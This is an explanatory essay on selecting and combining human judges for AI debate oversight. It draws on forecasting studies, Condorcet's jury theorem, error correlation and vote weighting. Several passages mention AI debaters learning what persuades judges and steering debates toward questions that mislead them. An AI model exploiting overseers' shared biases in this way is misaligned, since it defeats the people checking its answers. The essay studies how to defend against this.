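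In an earlier version of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a team led by Mark Himmelstein, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40 per cent of the variation. That version was better at spotting the worst forecasters than the best. In the newer version, a third of known superforecasters still scored below the top quarter. Some tasks separate poor forecasters from average ones and others separate good from excellent, so *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) saves time by choosing each person's next task based on their previous results.

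No debate experiment described here has used a test like this, but a rough calculation shows what one might achieve. In Michael's debates between people, the average judge was right about 86 per cent of the time. Suppose a company tested similar applicants and hired the top-scoring 10 per cent. If the test predicted judging as well as intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together predicted forecasting, they would be right about 88 per cent of the time. If it predicted judging as well as the one-hour forecasting test predicted forecasting, they would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

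Selection would matter more in consultancy with a human expert, where judges differed more. Choosing judges by a general ability test would raise accuracy from 75 per cent to about 81 per cent, and choosing them by a sample of the actual work would raise it to about 90 per cent. The estimates of how much judges differ come from only 19 people, but they suggest that a work sample would screen judges far better than a general ability test.

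### Does the skill carry across subjects?

Developers most need judges for questions whose answers nobody knows, so they would have to test judges on other questions and hope the skill carries over. The skill does carry over within world politics. When Mellers and colleagues sorted their questions by region, length and type of answer, people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others.

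It carries over less reliably to technology. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on risks to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But superforecasters did worse on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that AI models later reached on three benchmarks. Experts had given them 21, 25 and 44 per cent, and superforecasters 9, 7 and 20 per cent.

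Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

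These misses are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than they seem, because the questions all depend on how fast AI improves, and misjudging that leads to many wrong answers at once. Subject knowledge didn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Superforecasters learn to start from how often similar things have happened before, and that habit may have misled them about a technology whose progress was speeding up.

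Selected forecasters have also lost most of their lead over AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a different set of questions. Even carefully selected people may therefore soon be weaker than the AIs they judge. This does not rule out superjudges, because debate is designed for judges who are weaker than the debaters.

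Debate judging also differs from forecasting in that trained debaters adapt their arguments to the judge's mistakes. This could matter more than the difference in subject. Nobody knows whether superforecasters would keep their advantage against an opponent who had learned what persuades them.

### How companies screen labellers

Companies usually screen labellers by having them do a sample of the work. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a test that compared their rankings of AI answers with those of its own researchers (Ouyang and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Other common checks are trick questions that catch people who aren't reading, and questions with known answers mixed into the ordinary work.

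Short tests are imprecise. Suppose good labellers are right 80 per cent of the time, weaker ones are right 65 per cent of the time, and the pass mark is 15 out of 20. About 80 per cent of the good labellers and 25 per cent of the weaker ones will pass. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 73, about 97 per cent of the good labellers and 6 per cent of the weaker ones will pass. A company can spread those questions over a labeller's first few weeks instead of asking them all before hiring.

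In a test for selecting labellers, the choice of questions matters as much as the number. Trick questions mostly catch inattention, which causes random errors. To detect errors that labellers share, the test needs pairs in which a confident, well-formatted answer is wrong and a plainer one is right. Someone must also check the facts behind the official answers. If the company's researchers like long answers, a test of agreement with them will select labellers who share that preference.

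### Choosing judges without an answer key

The hardest questions about AI may never have an official answer to score judges against, whereas forecasters eventually find out what happened. Irving and Askell suggested filtering judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or known experts. They added that researchers would still need some questions with known answers to test whether this filter works, and that it could bias the choice of judges.

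Forecasting has a milder version of the problem, which Himmelstein (2021) calls a cold start, because nobody can score new forecasters until some events have happened. One solution is to treat the crowd's average as the truth until then. If the crowd gives an event 80 per cent, someone who said 75 per cent gets a penalty of (0.80 − 0.75)², or 0.0025, and someone who said 30 per cent gets 0.25. In forecasting, these scores identify skilled people almost as well as scores based on real outcomes, because crowds are usually about right. With overseers, they would penalise anyone who resisted a fallacy that most others fell for.

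*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 measures of forecasting skill. Past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy, followed in order by how a person's forecasts compare with the crowd's, what the person does while forecasting, and tests of intelligence and thinking style. Expertise, such as qualifications or professional experience, is the weakest predictor.

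One measure that does not require knowing the right answers is coherence, or whether a person's probabilities fit together. A developer could ask a judge how likely a program is to work and, a week later, how likely it is to fail. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent. If they add up to 130, at least one is wrong, whether or not the program works. Coherence checks are therefore useful for rejecting judges, but they cannot show that the remaining ones are good, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

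### Why a majority can beat its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a jury is more reliable than its members. Suppose three judges choose between two answers, and each is independently right 65 per cent of the time. All three are right 27 per cent of the time (0.65³) and exactly two are right 44 per cent of the time (3 × 0.65² × 0.35), so the majority is right about 72 per cent of the time.

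For any odd number of judges n, each right with probability p, the formula is

P(majority is right) = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right.

| Number of judges | Each right 65% of the time | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% | 35% |
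| 11 | 85% | 63% | 25% |
| 51 | 99% | 76% | 7% |

The last column shows the other half of Condorcet's theorem. When each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Judges can easily be this unreliable on a question with a tempting wrong answer, such as the Linda problem.

Voting can be a cheaper way to improve verdicts than searching for exceptional judges. If judges' errors were independent, a majority of three average judges from Michael's debates would be right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for one judge chosen with an excellent test. Carro and colleagues used ordinary people as judges and found that combining three votes gave roughly the small gain that the theorem predicts.

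A bigger group may do worse if the extra members are weak. In Wilson's comparison, the ten best AI systems nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 systems fell 12 points behind them. Part of the difference between the two teams may be luck if the ten best were picked using the same questions.

### When jurors make the same mistakes

The theorem assumes independence: one judge's error on a question doesn't make another judge more likely to err on it. But some questions mislead most judges. Suppose that each judge is right 65 per cent of the time on four questions in five, and 40 per cent of the time on the fifth. A single judge is then right on 60 per cent of all questions, and a jury of 11 on 73 per cent. As juries grow, their accuracy levels off at about 80 per cent, because they get nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong.

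An AI trained to win would steer more debates towards misleading questions, and Voudouris warns that a jury with shared biases can then amplify the error. In this example, the jury of 11 does worse than a single judge once more than about 57 per cent of debates depend on a misleading question.

Developers can estimate how much two judges' errors overlap by giving them questions with known answers. If each gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about four. If they are both wrong on seven, their errors have a correlation of about 0.2. When a developer averages judges' probabilities, n judges with error correlation r are worth only

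n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, a jury of 11 is worth fewer than four independent judges, and even a jury of 1,000 is worth fewer than five. Beyond a dozen or so members, the money would be better spent on finding judges who make different mistakes.

### Giving some votes more weight

Giving every judge an equal vote can be less accurate than relying on the best judge alone. If one judge is right 80 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 74 per cent of the time. The best weight for each vote is the judge's log-odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 for the first judge and 0.41 for each of the others. The first judge should therefore outvote the other two together, but four judges like them who all agreed should outvote the first.

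These weights require a record of each judge's accuracy. Without one, developers could use judges' stated confidence, as AISI suggests, but this works only if confidence matches accuracy. A judge who claims to be 90 per cent sure but is right 60 per cent of the time would get a weight of 2.2, more than five times what their accuracy justifies.

The task format also affects how well confidence weighting works. In Carro's experiments, consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate, so weighting their votes by confidence could give the most influence to those the AI had misled most.

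The Good Judgment Project weighted forecasters by their past accuracy and effort. Its most successful method averaged their log-odds and multiplied the average by a constant estimated from the data. If three people each say 70 per cent, the average log-odds are 0.85. Multiplying by two gives 1.69, or 84 per cent. The adjustment makes sense when each person has different evidence, since three separate reasons are stronger than one. Jurors who have all read the same debate may be relying on the same evidence, so their average should stay nearer 70 per cent.

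### When a different kind of judge helps

A less accurate judge can improve a jury by making different mistakes. Suppose three jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time but always agree, because they trained together and think alike. Their majority is then no more accurate than any one of them. Replacing two of them with independent judges who are right only 65 per cent of the time raises the majority's accuracy to 74 per cent. If the new judges are right only 55 per cent of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 65 per cent. In this example, the new judges have to be right just over 60 per cent of the time to improve the majority.

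Which differences among jurors are useful depends on the error. In the COVID-19 consultancies, people who distrusted official advice seemed better at resisting an AI that argued for the wrong answer, so a jury of mainstream judges might have gained from including some of them. Mixing political views would do little to correct a preference for confident answers, which people on all sides probably share. For errors like that, a developer could instead give the jurors different tasks. One could check the sources, another could run the code, and a third could judge a version of the argument rewritten in a flat tone.

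### Voting alone or talking first

Discussion can spread good evidence, but it can also make errors less independent. In the Good Judgment Project, teams beat people who worked alone four years in a row. Team members had instructions on criticising one another constructively, and they shared news articles and explained their forecasts. In the first year, the project also tried showing people who worked alone the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. This was less effective than teamwork, so teams probably benefited from exchanging information and reasons, not just from knowing what others thought.

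Carro's judges gained nothing from talking to one another after a debate. They had all read the same transcript, so they had few new facts to share. They also talked for ten minutes at most, while the forecasters worked together for months and saw their scores. Jurors who each checked different claims would have more to discuss.

Jurors can also give a private verdict before they talk and another afterwards. In the Delphi technique, which Irving and Askell mention as a model from forecasting, experts similarly answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. A developer could compare the two sets of verdicts on questions with known answers to check whether the discussion corrected mistakes or only talked jurors out of correct answers.
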